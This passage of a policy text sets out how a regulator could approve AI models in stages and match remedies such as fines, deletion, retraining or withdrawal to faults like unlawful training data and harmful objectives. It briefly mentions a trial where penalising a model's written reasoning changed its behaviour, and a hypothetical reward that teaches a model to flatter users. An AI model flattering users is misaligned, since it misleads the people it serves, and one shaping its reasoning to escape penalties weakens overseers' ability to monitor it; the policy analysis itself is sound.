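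A regulator could approve a model in stages. The developer would submit its list of data sources before pre-training, its rewards and behavioural tests before post-training, and the test results before release. If unlawful data turned up later, approval of the sources could protect the model from deletion, provided the developer had told the truth. The data's owners could still claim compensation.

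A small trial run can cheaply reveal some problems with an objective. Google's small run showed what happened when a penalty reached a model's written reasoning. But a small model may not behave like a large one, so a developer would need to repeat the tests as training went on.

The main cost of approval is delay. The laboratory earns $50 million a month, so a two-week wait that shortened the model's time on sale would cost it $25 million. With a 20% chance of a fault that would do $10 million of harm, even a perfect check would prevent only $2 million of expected harm. Compulsory approval makes sense when a fault could do far more damage, or when the regulator can do its work while the developer prepares the run. For ordinary risks, requiring the records and inspecting a sample of developers would be cheaper.

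### Which remedy fits which fault

| Fault | Main remedy | Addition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful data added little to the model, and the harm is over | Harm-based fine | Pay the data's owner and let the developer keep the model |
| Unlawful data supplied most of the model's value | Model deletion, if the harm justifies it | Add a fine if deletion costs less than the harm-based fine |
| Users can extract private data from the model | Retraining order that excludes the data | Stop sales until the private data is secure |
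| The developer bought unlawful data after proper checks | Fine on the supplier | The developer pays for a licence |
| Further training can correct a harmful objective | Retraining order with a measured target | Charge for continuing harm, and fine a developer that ignored warnings |
| Nobody knows how to correct a harmful objective | Withdrawal from sale | Delete the weights if they would be dangerous in the wrong hands |
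| The developer hid a fault or destroyed records | Larger harm-based fine | Penalise the people responsible |

A fine is warranted less often for a harmful objective than for unlawful data, because the developer may have had no warning. It is easier to justify if the developer released the model or kept selling it after testers or users reported the problem.

Some models have both kinds of fault. Suppose a developer builds a reward from private conversations it had no right to use, and the reward teaches the model to flatter users. Further training might stop the flattery but leave private details in the weights. Rebuilding the model without the conversations might produce one that flatters users just as much, if the new ratings also favour agreement. The regulator would have to order each repair separately and test for both faults.
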